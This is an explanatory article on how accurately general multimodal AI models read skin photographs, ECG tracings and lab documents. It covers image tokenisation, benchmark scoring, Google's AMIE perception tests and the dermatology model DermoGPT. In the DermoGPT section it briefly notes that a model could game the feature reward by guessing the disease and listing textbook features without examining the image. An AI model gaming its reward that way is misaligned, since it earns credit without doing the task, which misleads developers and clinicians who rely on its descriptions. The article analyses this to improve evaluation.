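# How accurately general AI models read skin photographs, ECGs and clinical documents, and what that means for medical AI

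## What the images contain and how a model takes them in

A multimodal language model is an AI system that accepts images as well as text and answers in text. The best-known examples, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini, are general models, not built for medicine or for any single kind of image. People can still send them a photograph of a rash, a tracing of the heart's electrical activity (an electrocardiogram, or ECG) or a page of laboratory results and get a medical answer.

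Some systems use such pictures as part of a whole consultation. Google's research system AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) questions a patient by text chat, asks for a photograph or tracing where one would help, and ends with a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of the conditions that could explain the findings. *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (Saab, Freyberg and colleagues, 2025) explains that images are useful because patients struggle to put test results into words, and typed descriptions leave out details such as exact laboratory values. The benefit depends on how well the system reads the image. If it mistakes a scab for a blister, its next question will be based on the blister. How accurately general models read these pictures depends on what each kind of image contains and how the model processes it.

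### Skin photographs

Dermatologists use a shared vocabulary to describe a skin change before they name a disease. The International League of Dermatological Societies (ILDS) first published its list of terms in 1987 and revised it in 2016. The list's purpose is effective communication, according to the ILDS's *Glossary for Dermatology Terms*. The revised list has 13 basic terms and more than 100 descriptive ones, according to NEJM Journal Watch.

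Doctors call any abnormal area of skin a lesion. Six basic terms cover much of the description of a lesion's morphology, or form. The definitions here follow *Description of Skin Lesions* (Benedetti, 2026), a reference page of the Merck Manual.

| Term | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Macule | Flat change of colour, usually under 10 mm across; a larger one is a patch | Freckle, flat mole |
| Papule | Raised lesion, usually under 10 mm across | Wart, insect bite |
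| Plaque | Raised or sunken lesion over 10 mm across | Psoriasis |
| Nodule | Firm lesion that extends into the deeper skin or the tissue below | Cyst, lipoma |
| Vesicle | Fluid-filled blister under 10 mm across; a larger one is a bulla | Herpes |
| Ulcer | Loss of the outer skin layer and at least part of the layer beneath | Pressure injury |

A photograph does not always hold enough information to apply these terms. Size separates a macule from a patch, but a photograph without a ruler has no scale. Doctors also disagree on the cut-off. *Skin cancer*, a guide for dentists, puts it at 5 mm, so a flat brown spot 7 mm across is a patch in that guide and a macule in Benedetti's scheme. Other terms depend on touch, such as "firm", "fluctuant" and "rock-hard" in the international glossary. Pressing on a red spot also shows whether the colour fades, which it does not do when the cause is a tiny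 bleed under the skin. A dermatologist or a model working from a photograph has to infer from shadow and shine what touch would reveal.

Colour depends on the patient's skin tone as well as the disease. Redness can be hard to see in darker skin, where inflammation may look violet or just darker than the skin around it. To identify hives in darker skin, Benedetti recommends looking for swelling or a change in texture.

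Distribution means where lesions appear on the body and how they are arranged. Psoriasis commonly affects the scalp, elbows and knees, while lichen planus, an itchy inflammatory rash, often appears on the wrists and forearms. A ring with a clear centre suggests ringworm, but it also occurs in secondary syphilis and some drug reactions, and few patterns are unique to one disease. A close-up that shows a lesion's surface well usually doesn't show the distribution.

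### ECG tracings

An ECG machine picks up the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the limbs and chest. The standard recording has 12 leads, each showing the same heartbeats from a different angle, and the machine draws each lead as a trace on a grid. According to StatPearls (2026), a medical reference library, the paper moves at 25 mm per second, and one millivolt (mV) moves the pen 10 mm. A small square of 1 mm is therefore 40 milliseconds (ms) wide and 0.1 mV high. Five small squares make a large one, 200 ms wide, and a standard 10-second strip is 250 mm long.

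Each normal heartbeat produces the same sequence of marks on an ECG. The P wave is a small bump that appears as the heart's upper chambers activate. The QRS complex is a sharp spike that appears as the lower chambers activate, and the T wave appears as they recover. The ST segment, between the QRS complex and the T wave, normally sits close to the baseline. The PR interval runs from the start of the P wave to the start of the QRS complex, and the QT interval runs from the start of the QRS complex to the end of the T wave.

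Much of ECG diagnosis consists of comparing these lengths and heights with thresholds, which *Precision Medicine for Electrocardiogram Interpretation* (Namjouyan, Sejdić and colleagues, 2025) sets out. A normal PR interval lasts 120 to 200 ms; a longer one suggests first-degree atrioventricular (AV) block, a delay in the signal between the upper and lower chambers. A QRS complex longer than 120 ms points to a conduction fault in the lower chambers. The QT interval, corrected for heart rate, counts as prolonged at 450 ms or more in men and 460 ms or more in women.

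The margins for the ST segment are about as thin. In most leads, an elevation of 0.1 mV, one small square, is abnormal. In leads V2 and V3, the limit is 0.15 mV for women, 0.2 mV for men of 40 and over, and 0.25 mV for younger men. The classic ECG sign of a heart attack is new ST elevation in at least two neighbouring leads, so a reader has to know which lead each trace comes from as well as measure it.

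Heart rate requires less precise measurement. A clinician can count the spikes in a 10-second strip and multiply by six, or divide 300 by the number of large squares between two spikes.

### Clinical documents

A laboratory report seems the easiest of the three to read because it is printed text. Under the US Code of Federal Regulations (2011), a report must identify the patient and give the date, the test and the result, with units or an interpretation where they apply. The laboratory must also make its reference interval, the range of normal values, available to whoever ordered the test. A number means little without that range. MedlinePlus, the US National Library of Medicine's site for patients, illustrates this with an LDL cholesterol result of 125 or 80. Many laboratories add a flag, such as H for high or L for low.

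Each row of a laboratory report links a test name to its value, unit, reference range and flag. A model that transcribes every character correctly but pairs potassium with the value one line down has misread the report. If the model cannot read a reference range, filling it in from general medical knowledge is unsafe, because each laboratory sets its own ranges.

### How an image becomes tokens

A language model processes text as tokens, small units that are often fragments of words. Images must also be converted into tokens, and detail can be lost at several points in the conversion.

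The software first resizes the image. Alibaba's original Qwen-VL resized every image to 448 × 448 pixels. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) reports that since Qwen2-VL, the number of tokens has varied with the size of the image. In late 2026, Anthropic's *Vision* guide listed limits of 2,576 pixels on the long edge and 4,784 tokens for Claude 4.7 and later models, and 1,568 pixels and 1,568 tokens for other Claude models. Anthropic publishes the resizing code, so a developer can calculate in advance how many pixels an ECG tracing will keep. OpenAI lets developers choose the level of detail. GPT-6 Astra's low setting fits the image within 512 × 512 pixels, and its default keeps all but very large images at their original size.

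Shrinking an image blends neighbouring pixels, and no later step can recover a thin line that has merged into its background. Anthropic warns that heavy JPEG compression, used to reduce file size before an image is sent, can also make text difficult to read.

Next the vision encoder, the part of the model that handles pixels, cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. Smaller patches preserve finer detail but make a longer sequence and require more computation, a trade-off that *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) says quietly influences many practical systems. *ResVision* (AllSpark Team, December 2026) traced what information survives each stage of Qwen3.8's encoder, which uses 16 × 16 pixel patches. Cutting and converting the patches lost very little, since a simple decoder could reconstruct even very fine patterns from the resulting numbers.

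More detail was lost after the patch stage. The encoder passes the patches through layers that combine information across patches, then merges every 2 × 2 block of patches into one token, which covers 32 × 32 pixels. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the same merging step in an earlier model. After the full encoder, the decoder could recover most of the variation in a pattern only if the pattern repeated every 42 pixels or so, or less often. The team also fed in pairs of fine striped patterns with the light and dark stripes swapped. On a scale where 0 means the same direction and 2 means opposite directions, the two versions were 1.42 apart after the patch stage but only 0.07 apart in the final tokens, so the rest of the model received almost the same input for both.

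Other models compress images more. Google's Gemma 3 splits an 896 × 896 image into 4,096 patches and then averages every 16 patches into one token, leaving 256 tokens, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026).

Finally, the language model receives the image tokens along with the words of the question and writes its answer one token at a time. It can fail to use information that the image tokens contain. The AllSpark Team placed between 6 and 20 small shapes in a strip ten tokens wide and asked the model to count them. A simple classifier working directly from the image tokens got the number right every time. The language model was right in 93 to 100% of trials when there were fewer shapes than tokens, in 27% when the numbers were equal, and never when there were more shapes.

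Enlarging the picture helps, which is good evidence that the detail was already in it. In one photograph, the model counted three stripes on a shoe that has four, but counted correctly after the team enlarged the whole image fourfold. Across 29 general (non-medical) benchmarks and four models, choosing the enlargement to suit each image raised average scores by 0.7 to 2.7 percentage points, so enlargement only partly solves the problem.

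Zooming in on part of an image can make a model lose track of where that part belongs. When the AllSpark Team cut crops down to an eighth of the original width, the rate at which a crop's tokens matched the right place in the full image fell from 100% to 28%. In a related test, sending the full image again beside the crop recovered part of the loss. On an ECG, where neighbouring chest leads can look much alike, a model that loses its place could assign a correct finding to the wrong lead.

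### A worked example: the PR interval in pixels

A 10-second ECG strip is 250 mm long, so an image that shows it 1,500 pixels wide has 6 pixels per millimetre. A PR interval of 200 ms, the upper limit of normal, is 5 mm long, or 30 pixels. The difference between a normal interval of 200 ms and an abnormal one of 210 ms is 1.5 pixels. One 16-pixel patch spans about 107 ms, and one merged token of 32 pixels spans 213 ms, longer than any normal PR interval.

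The grid that a clinician would rely on is harder for a model to resolve than the waves. Small squares repeat every 6 pixels and large ones every 30, both finer than the 42-pixel limit in Qwen3.8's encoder. At 75 beats a minute, the 20 small squares between one spike and the next share fewer than four tokens, which is the crowded condition in which the language model never counted correctly. The 12 or 13 spikes, however, are spread over 47 tokens. On geometry alone, a model should find heart rate much easier to read than the PR interval.

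This shows why fine measurement is hard. It does not show that it is impossible. A shift of 1.5 pixels still changes the numbers that describe a patch, and a model could learn to use that change, much as the simple classifier recovered counts that the language model missed. The size of the image also matters a great deal. Suppose the same strip fills the width of a photograph measuring 3,840 × 2,160 pixels. The published resizing rules then give the following:

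| Model and setting | Width of strip after resizing | 200 ms | 10 ms | Time spanned by one token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, default | 3,840 px | 77 px | 3.8 px | 83 ms |
| Claude 4.7 and later | 2,576 px | 52 px | 2.6 px | 109 ms |
| Claude, standard resolution | 1,456 px | 29 px | 1.5 px | 192 ms |
| Gemma 3 | 896 px | 18 px | 0.9 px | 625 ms |
| GPT-6 Astra, low | 512 px | 10 px | 0.5 px | 625 ms |

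The top and bottom rows use the same model and the same photograph, so an accuracy figure for "GPT-6 Astra on ECGs" is hard to interpret without the image setting.

Anthropic and OpenAI both warn against relying on their models for specialised scans such as CT. Neither lists skin photographs or ECGs among its models' limits, but OpenAI does list small text and tasks that need precise localisation, and reading a printed ECG involves both.

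### Perception, knowledge and reasoning

Suppose a model looks at an ECG with a PR interval of 220 ms and answers that the patient has no AV block. It may have measured the interval wrongly, which is a failure of perception, the ability to report what is visible in an image before interpreting it. It may have lacked the medical knowledge that 200 ms is the upper limit of normal. Or it may have had the measurement and the limit right but reasoned to the wrong conclusion. These failures need different remedies, because better images won't correct a wrong threshold, and a model that can't locate the start of the P wave won't learn to do so by reading more medical text.

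*ECG-Reasoning-Benchmark* (Oh, Chung and colleagues, 2026) tests these abilities separately. For each finding that a diagnosis requires, the model first picks the relevant criterion, which takes knowledge. It then reports whether the finding is present in the tracing, which takes perception. The next step is grounding, in which the model must identify the leads, the part of the strip or the range of measured values that shows the finding. Finally, it decides whether the evidence so far supports the diagnosis.

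Grounding is a separate step because a model can give the right answer without relying on the image. The patient's age and symptoms may be enough to guess the diagnosis, and a fluent description of a textbook case can be mistaken for a description of the image. A reported finding that the image does not contain is usually called a hallucinated finding, whether it comes from a model or a clinician. Researchers can check for guessing by withholding the image (a no-image control) or substituting another patient's (a mismatched-image control). If the answers barely change, they did not depend on the image. Before building a model into a larger system, developers can also try it on isolated medical images, which is called a baseline perception test.

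### How the tests keep score

The common measure for a ranked list of diagnoses is top-k accuracy, the share of cases in which the correct diagnosis is among the first k on the model's list. For example, a correct diagnosis listed third counts toward top-3 accuracy but not top-1. The score can only rise or stay the same as k grows, so it makes no sense to compare one model's top-10 accuracy with another's top-1.

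Measuring accuracy on a yes-or-no question, such as whether a mole needs urgent attention, takes two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the illness whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the test clears. Even when both are high, most flags can be wrong if the illness is rare. If 10 of 1,000 patients have melanoma, a model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags 9 of those 10 and also 99 of the other 990, so only one flag in twelve is right.

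Plain accuracy, the share of answers that are correct, depends heavily on the mix of cases. If a tenth of the patients are ill, a model that always answers "no" scores 90%. Oh and colleagues avoid this problem by using equal numbers of ECG tracings with and without each diagnosis, so guessing scores 50%.

They also report completion, the share of cases in which a model gets every step in the chain right. This is a strict standard, and they acknowledge that it may be too conservative. A model that is right 80% of the time at each step would complete a chain of 12 independent steps in only about 7% of cases. A model can therefore have a low completion figure even if it does fairly well on each step.

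The natural measure for an ECG interval is the mean absolute error, the average size of the gap between the model's number and the correct one. An average error of 30 ms would be serious for a PR interval, because the whole normal range is 80 ms wide. For a laboratory report, a tester can mark each field as an exact match or a miss. Under that rule, a potassium of 41 in place of 4.1 is a miss, even though the two differ only by a decimal point.

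## How Google tested image reading before building a diagnostic chatbot

Google's first versions of AMIE worked with text alone. Before letting the system handle images, the company tested how well the general models that might power it read skin photographs, ECG tracings and clinical documents outside any conversation. Saab and colleagues call accurate perception a "critical precursor" to diagnostic conversation. They tested Gemini 1.5 Flash, the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the results helped them choose Gemini 2.0 Flash.

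Testing image reading before building a chatbot is sensible, and other developers could do the same. It is less clear whether these tests measured perception. That depends on what the models received, what they had to answer and how the team marked the answers.

| Test | What the model received | What it had to produce | How the team scored it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCIN | Skin photographs and patient context, such as demographics and symptoms | Probable diagnoses, in order | Top-1, top-3 and top-10 accuracy; a second language model decided which answers matched |
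| PTB-XL | An ECG drawn as an image, and patient context | Up to ten probable diagnoses, with no options to choose from | Top-1, top-3 and top-10 accuracy |
| ECG-QA | An ECG drawn as an image, and a question about it | An answer to the question | Exact match |
| ClinicalDoc-QA | Images of the pages of a clinical document, and a question | An answer to the question | Exact match |

### Skin photographs

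SCIN, the Skin Condition Image Network, is a public collection of photographs that people took of their own skin. *Crowdsourcing Dermatology Images with Google Search Ads* (Ward, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team recruited contributors by advertising to US adults who searched on a phone for phrases such as "rash pictures". They gathered 10,408 images from 5,033 contributions in about eight months from March 2023. Their web form asked for a close-up, a shot from an angle and a shot of the whole affected body part, so a complete case shows the distribution of the lesions as well as their surface. More than half of the problems had started within the past week, and 89% were allergic, infectious or inflammatory. Tumours made up less than 5%, which makes SCIN a poor test of whether a model can spot skin cancer.

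Dermatologists listed the likely conditions from the photographs and anything the contributor had reported, without examining anyone in person. Three dermatologists reviewed each of the first 750 submissions that came with health and demographic details, and one reviewed each of the others. Ward and colleagues warn that the labels "should not be considered equivalent to a clinical diagnosis".

The labels are also lists rather than single answers. According to *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (Dolphin and Knowles, 2026), SCIN gives a dermatologist's first choice a weight of 1, the second 1/2 and the third 1/3, then adds up the weights for each condition and scales the totals to sum to 1. Suppose one dermatologist lists eczema and then contact dermatitis, another lists only contact dermatitis, and a third lists ringworm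 and then eczema. Eczema and contact dermatitis tie at 37.5% each, and ringworm gets 25%. Saab and colleagues scored the models against the "ground truth" condition, but they do not explain how they handled ties.

Google's researchers used a grader model because doctors have several names for the same disease. Ringworm of the body is also called tinea corporis, and a program that compared spellings would treat the two names as different diagnoses. The researchers don't report the grader's error rate. They checked a similar automated rater against specialists, but on information gathering, management plans and hallucination, not on matching diagnoses.

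A second skin dataset, *PAD-UFES-20* (Pacheco, Lima and colleagues, 2020), has more reliable labels and a narrower population. It was collected through a free skin-treatment programme in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo. It holds 2,298 smartphone images of 1,641 lesions and covers only six diagnoses: basal cell carcinoma, squamous cell carcinoma, melanoma, ordinary moles, and two kinds of keratosis (rough or scaly growths). Biopsies confirmed every cancer and 58.4% of the lesions overall. Most of the patients were descendants of European immigrants, and many had spent their working lives on farms in the sun.

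Saab and colleagues mention PAD-UFES-20 and SCIN when they introduce the perception tests, but PAD-UFES-20 is not among the four tests they scored. They used it later, in simulated consultations.

### ECG tracings

The images in both ECG tests come from PTB-XL. *PTB-XL, a large publicly available electrocardiography dataset* (Wagner, Strodthoff and colleagues, 2020) describes 21,837 ten-second, 12-lead recordings from 18,885 patients, made between 1989 and 1996. A later release has 21,799 recordings, according to *ECG-image-database*. Up to two cardiologists annotated each recording with statements from a standard list of 71. The diagnostic statements fall into 5 broad classes and 24 subclasses.

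For 31.2% of the recordings, the labels began with a report generated by the ECG machine rather than a human reader. Wagner and colleagues divided the data into ten parts and set aside the ninth and tenth, which have the most reliable labels, for validation and testing. Saab and colleagues do not state which or how many recordings they used.

PTB-XL stores each ECG as a series of voltages, 500 per second in each lead. Saab and colleagues turned these signals into images with ECG-Image-Kit, a program that imitates the layout, paper and grid of a clinical printout, and a clinical reviewer checked the results. They chose images because patients share ECGs as pictures. They note that this made the task harder than the usual PTB-XL benchmark, in which a program receives the signal itself. The model also had to name diagnoses without a list of options, which made the task harder still. Their description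 omits the image size in pixels, which determines how many pixels a PR interval spans.

The marking was lenient in one respect, because the team compared the answers with the 24 subclasses, one of which covers first-, second- and third-degree AV block. In first-degree block the signal to the lower chambers is only delayed, but in third-degree block it doesn't reach them at all. PTB-XL has 797 recordings of first-degree block and 16 of third-degree block, so a model could do well on this subclass without being able to tell the two apart.

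A top-1 score on PTB-XL is also hard to judge without knowing how many normal recordings the test included. Cardiologists labelled 9,528 of the dataset's 21,837 recordings normal, so a model that always put "normal ECG" first would have a top-1 accuracy of about 44% over the whole dataset.

ECG-QA is a set of questions about the same recordings. Saab and colleagues used its single-ECG portion, which has 41,093 test questions. The questions were validated by experts and cover diagnoses, the stage of a heart attack, the direction of the heart's electrical axis, noise in the recording and numerical measurements. Those about noise and measurements are almost purely tests of perception. But the benchmark mixes yes-or-no, multiple-choice and open questions, and the team reported one exact-match score for all of them. Random guessing would get about half of the yes-or-no questions right and almost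 none of the measurements, so the combined score doesn't show whether a model can measure an interval.

### Clinical documents

To build ClinicalDoc-QA, the team picked 81 notes from a private collection of about 21,000 de-identified notes and records and formatted them as PDFs. It generated questions and answers automatically, and clinical staff corrected them. The team then saved every page as an image, so the model had to read it as a picture.

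One sample question is about a patient's haemoglobin result and its reference range. A model must read the correct row to answer it, which makes ClinicalDoc-QA a better test of perception than the SCIN task. Exact-match scoring also works well for numbers. It works less well for another sample question, about the patient's chief complaint, because a model that answers "difficulty breathing" would be marked wrong if the answer key has "shortness of breath".

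However, the test is small. Its questions all come from 81 notes, and the team divided them between a training set and a test set without reporting the size of either. The pages were converted directly from a PDF, so they lack the glare, folds and blur that a phone photograph can have. The collection is also private, so outside researchers can't repeat this test, though they can repeat the other three on public data.

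### What the models scored

Gemini 1.5 Pro beat the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash on all four tests. Gemini 2.0 Flash, also a small model, matched or beat Gemini 1.5 Pro on all four. Saab and colleagues describe its reading of skin images and clinical documents as robust, but call its ECG performance "sufficient for a baseline" and attribute its limits to the difficulty of interpreting ECGs from static images.

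They published these scores only as a chart, so the closest printed figures come from their simulated consultations. In these, Gemini 2.0 Flash questioned an artificial patient and could see the image, but it did not use AMIE's reasoning framework.

| Cases | Correct diagnosis listed first | Correct diagnosis in the first ten |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical documents | 89% | 96% |
| PAD-UFES-20 skin photographs | 75% | 86% |
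| SCIN skin photographs | 49% | 71% |
| PTB-XL ECGs | 20% | 46% |

These scores depend on the patient's answers as well as on how well the model read the image, but they give an idea of what "sufficient for a baseline" might mean. In more than half of the ECG cases, the model's list of up to ten diagnoses did not include the right one. The patients' histories should, if anything, have made the task easier, since Gemini had made up their symptoms to fit the condition on the ECG.

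### Diagnosis as a stand-in for perception

Saab and colleagues write in their main text that they assessed how well the models could describe the morphology, colour and distribution of skin lesions. However, SCIN, the skin test they scored, asked for a diagnosis based on the photograph and patient context, and the score did not depend on whether the model described the lesion's appearance correctly.

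In one of the paper's sample conversations, a patient describes raised red spots in a line, itching that gets worse at night and a husband who has started to itch as well. AMIE puts scabies at the top of its working list of diagnoses before it sees a photograph. Saab and colleagues suggest that AMIE may also reach the right diagnosis after misreading an image. That would be good for patients, but it also means that a correct diagnosis is weak evidence that AMIE read the image correctly.

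The context may even have included the description the model was supposed to produce. On SCIN's web form, contributors could describe the affected skin as raised or bumpy, flat, rough or flaky, or filled with fluid, with diagrams to explain the terms, and say where on the body the problem was. Ward and colleagues found that contributors answered these two questions more often than any others. Saab and colleagues mention demographics and symptoms as examples of the context they supplied but don't list every field. If texture and body site were included, the model was given much of the morphology and some of the distribution in words.

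The context could hide large differences in how well models read photographs. Suppose that models diagnose 60% of cases correctly when they have read the photograph correctly and, thanks to the context, 40% when they have not. A model that reads 90% of photographs correctly will then have a diagnostic accuracy of 58% (0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 40%), and one that reads only half of them correctly will have an accuracy of 50%. The 40-point gap in reading photographs shrinks to 8 points in diagnosis, which is easy to miss in a small test.

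Context can also move the score in either direction. Dolphin and Knowles gave newer models 78 SCIN cases, first with the photographs alone and then with the contributors' details added. They scored each model by how often its first diagnosis appeared on at least one of two dermatologists' lists. With the added details, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 43% to 50%, while Gemini 3 Flash Preview fell from 55% to 51%. The size of these shifts is uncertain with only 78 cases, but the photographs were the same both times, so a score that includes context reflects more than how well a model reads images.

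A model can also read a picture correctly and still be marked wrong. It may describe a rash correctly but choose the wrong one of two diseases that look alike, or it may disagree with a label that other dermatologists would also dispute. Dolphin and Knowles compared each dermatologist with the other two who had reviewed the same case. The dermatologist's first diagnosis matched the top choice of the other two only 29% of the time, and in about a quarter of comparisons their full lists of diagnoses did not overlap at all. These cases were harder than the average SCIN case, and the researchers had to infer from the order of the labels which dermatologist had given which diagnosis. Even so, a model that read every picture correctly could not score close to 100% against labels like these.

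The two skin datasets would allow a more direct test of whether the model can see the features it describes. PAD-UFES-20 records whether each lesion is raised, and often its diameter, based on an appointment where doctors saw the patient. SCIN has contributors' answers about texture. A developer could withhold these fields, ask the model whether the lesion is raised, and compare its answer with the record. The test would be imperfect because SCIN's contributors are not dermatologists and a photograph may not show a slight elevation that a finger can feel.

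### Confidence without a pass mark

Saab and colleagues conclude that Gemini 2.0 Flash had the "necessary foundational perceptual grounding" for all three kinds of image. They compared the models only with one another, not with doctors reading the same images, and set no pass mark in advance, so it is unclear what ECG score they would have considered too low. The threshold could have been simple, such as matching the primary care physicians later compared with AMIE, or missing no more than a stated share of heart attacks.

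In the paper, Google's researchers answer this kind of criticism by describing the tests as a confidence check and a way to compare versions of Gemini, and they say they weren't aiming for state-of-the-art results. They also acknowledge that their tasks, inputs and data splits differ from those of published benchmarks, which makes direct comparison difficult. They considered perception alongside reasoning, conversational fluency and speed.

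The reply is a reasonable defence of the choice of model. All three models faced the same noisy labels and the same helpful context, so Gemini 2.0 Flash's lead over Gemini 1.5 Flash is probably a real difference, though it could reflect greater medical knowledge, better perception or both. The team also did not rely on these tests alone, since specialists later rated how AMIE interpreted images in consultations with patient actors. The reply is less convincing as evidence that the model's perception was good enough, because the best of three models could still read ECGs poorly.

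The team tried to improve ECG reading by fine-tuning Gemini 2.0 Flash (training it further on medical examples). In simulated consultations, this significantly raised diagnostic accuracy for ECGs but brought no similar benefit for skin images or documents. According to the paper's text, the model's management plans (its advice on tests and treatment) became less appropriate for skin and ECG cases, but according to the caption of the accompanying chart, the ECG plans improved. The team kept the general model as it was, in effect accepting weaker ECG reading in exchange for a model that was better at conversation overall.

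### Newer models

The scores are now mostly of historical interest. When Google announced the image-reading version of AMIE in May 2025, it already had a newer model. Saab and Freyberg (2025), in *AMIE gains vision*, reported that replacing Gemini 2.0 Flash with Gemini 2.5 Flash raised top-3 accuracy from 59% to 65% in simulated consultations. By September 2026, Dolphin and Knowles were testing Gemini 3 Flash Preview, which cost less than half a US cent per case. On their strictest measure, it agreed with the dermatologists' consensus 29% of the time, the same as an individual dermatologist. They left out the leading models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, because of cost and access, so they regard their results as the minimum of what AI could do.

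The method has stayed useful longer than the scores, because developers can run the same kind of test on each new model before building on it. Google has also continued to test perception separately. *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* presents a later version of AMIE that talks with patients over live video. To guide its development, Google's researchers created a taxonomy of the clinical cues that can be seen or heard on a video call, and automated tests for them. Developers can use a list of cues to check whether a model detected each one, regardless of its diagnosis.

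## Describing skin lesions: morphology, colour and distribution

Google's skin tests scored only the diagnosis, so they could not show whether a model had mistaken a scab for a blister. Other researchers have tested description directly by giving a model a photograph and checking which features it reports, regardless of which disease it names.

A good description needs several kinds of feature. In *Multi-Dataset Diagnostic Utility of Clinical Visual Concepts in AI Systems for Dermatology*, Wermelinger, Lionetti and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to sort 20,411 skin records into nine broad disease groups using only lists of features, not the images. It scored 0.83 with all 48 features, 0.71 with shapes alone and 0.69 with colours alone, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

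### How researchers score a description

One method compares the model's answer with a checklist that a dermatologist has filled in. *SkinCon* (Daneshjou, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) is an early example. Two dermatologists chose 48 terms, such as plaque, scale and erosion, and one dermatologist marked which applied to each of 3,886 photographs.

Agreement on a checklist can look better than it is when most boxes are left blank. When two other dermatologists independently labelled 956 of the SkinCon images, they agreed with the original labels 94% of the time. But images in a sample of 323 had an average of only 3.3 features labelled, so an annotator who ticked nothing would match about 93% of the boxes. Daneshjou and colleagues do not say whether their 94% counts shared blanks. In *DermaVQA-DAS*, a later dataset of patients' photographs by Yim, Ben Abacha and colleagues (2025), agreement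 among the three annotators was 0.93 when shared blanks counted and 0.51 on F1, which ignores them.

Wermelinger and colleagues took some of their labels from written captions, and they warn that this method tends to treat features nobody mentioned as absent. Definitions of lesion types also differ. In SkinCon, a raised lesion over 1 cm wide is a plaque if it is less than 1 cm high and a nodule if it is higher, whereas the Merck Manual defines a nodule by how deep it goes. A photograph rarely shows height or depth well enough to apply either definition.

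A second method compares a model's free-text description with an expert's. *DermoGPT* (Ru, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses it in a test called DermoBench. A language model splits the expert's description into at most 25 claims and marks each as supported, partly supported, contradicted or left out by the tested model's description. The score is the share of claims supported, with partial support counting half, minus half the share contradicted or wrongly added. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash's description supported 5 of 17 claims and contradicted 7, so it scored 8.8 out of 100 (5/17 − ½ × 7/17).

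The judge is not given the image, so a model that describes the lesion correctly can lose marks if the reference is wrong or incomplete. The ranking of models can also depend on the judge. For lesion descriptions, GPT-4o-mini scored slightly higher than the small open model Qwen3-VL-8B with Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge (34.6 against 33.2), but lower with GPT-5 as judge (31.3 against 37.7).

Finally, experts can rate the answers directly. In *Adapting Large Language Models to Mitigate Skin Tone Biases in Clinical Dermatology* (2025), dermatologists rated the output of SkinGPT-4, a specialised skin model, on 300 SCIN cases for diagnostic accuracy, informativeness, usefulness to doctors and usefulness to patients. A fluent answer could score well on most of these measures while describing a feature that isn't in the photograph.

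Ratings and text comparison can also give very different results. Ru and colleagues had dermatologists rate descriptions and reasoning drafted by Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the average ratings ranged from 3.88 to 4.60 out of 5. The same model scored only 40 out of 100 when the judge compared its free-form descriptions with the reference texts. The prompt for the drafts listed the terms to use, while a typical test question asked only for the important features, so some of the gap probably comes from differences in wording and choice of detail.

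### DermoBench and DermoGPT

DermoBench has 33,999 questions in 11 tasks: four on morphology, four on diagnosis, two on reasoning and one on fairness across skin types. Most of the questions are multiple choice. The 3,600 open-ended questions come from 900 images, each used in four tasks. Gemini drafted the reference answers, and dermatologists corrected them line by line against the images.

In the morphology tasks, a model describes a lesion freely, lists its features in a fixed vocabulary and then describes it, or answers multiple-choice questions about single features. One set of questions uses dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a magnifying instrument, and the other uses ordinary photographs from SkinCon, which are closer to what a patient would send.

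| Model | Free description | Feature list and description | Dermoscopic features | Features in ordinary photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 35 | 52 | 41 | 61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37 | 56 | 30 | 59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40 | 53 | 39 | 67 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 50 | 57 | 46 | 61 |
| DermoGPT | 45 | 60 | 57 | 77 |
| Clinicians | 73 | 79 | 83 | 92 |

The first two columns are the judge's scores out of 100, and the last two are percentages correct. On ordinary photographs, the general models in the table picked the right feature about 60 to 67% of the time, compared with 92% for clinicians. That is a large gap on a basic skill, although these models date from 2024 and 2025 and stronger ones have since replaced them.

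The human figures are rougher than they look. Clinicians answered only a random sample of 100 cases per task. Ru and colleagues describe recruiting only two clinicians for all the expert work, so the people who set the human baseline had probably also corrected the reference answers. Even so, they scored only 73 on free description, which suggests that no one should expect a model to get near 100.

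DermoGPT, the specialised model, started as Qwen3-VL-8B. Ru and colleagues first trained it on examples drawn from 14 public skin datasets, then used reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several answers to a question and training favours those with the highest reward. The reward is a sum:

reward = correct answer + closeness of diagnosis + gate × feature match + valid format

Closeness of diagnosis, scored from 0 to 1, measures how near the model's diagnosis is to the correct one in a tree of diseases. Feature match, also scored from 0 to 1, measures the overlap between the features the model lists and those in the reference, with more weight on features typical of the true disease. The gate is a number between 0 and 1 that scales the credit for features, and it rises steeply as closeness of diagnosis passes the median for the group of sampled answers. With the published settings,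 an answer 0.2 above the median keeps 88% of its credit for features, and an answer 0.2 below keeps 12%. The model therefore scores highest when it gets both the features and the disease right.

Ru and colleagues tested the parts of this reward separately. When they rewarded only correct answers and valid format, the free-description score fell from 41.7 to 35.1, whereas with the full reward it rose to 43.9. The drop is direct evidence that training a model to name diseases can make it worse at describing them. Removing only the gate made little difference to the free-description score (43.3) but lowered the feature-list score from 59.3 to 56.0.

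One weakness of the gate is that a model can guess the disease from a general impression and list its textbook features. It will often be right about the features, and so earn the reward without having looked for them. The penalty for listing absent features limits this strategy but does not rule it out.

Ru and colleagues' results do not support their claim that DermoGPT beats 16 other models on all 11 tasks. Qwen3-VL-32B, a general model four times the size, did better on free description, and several general models did better on fairness. DermoGPT did lead on structured questions, where its training used the same kind of vocabulary as the test.

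### Morphology

Yim and colleagues tested six general models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on photographs that patients had sent with questions. The models answered multiple-choice questions about 100 cases. They scored between 72 and 76% on the type of lesion (raised, flat, crusted and so on) and between 84 and 90% on whether there was one lesion or several. Scores on texture varied much more, from 43% for o4-mini to 74% for o3, with only three options per question.

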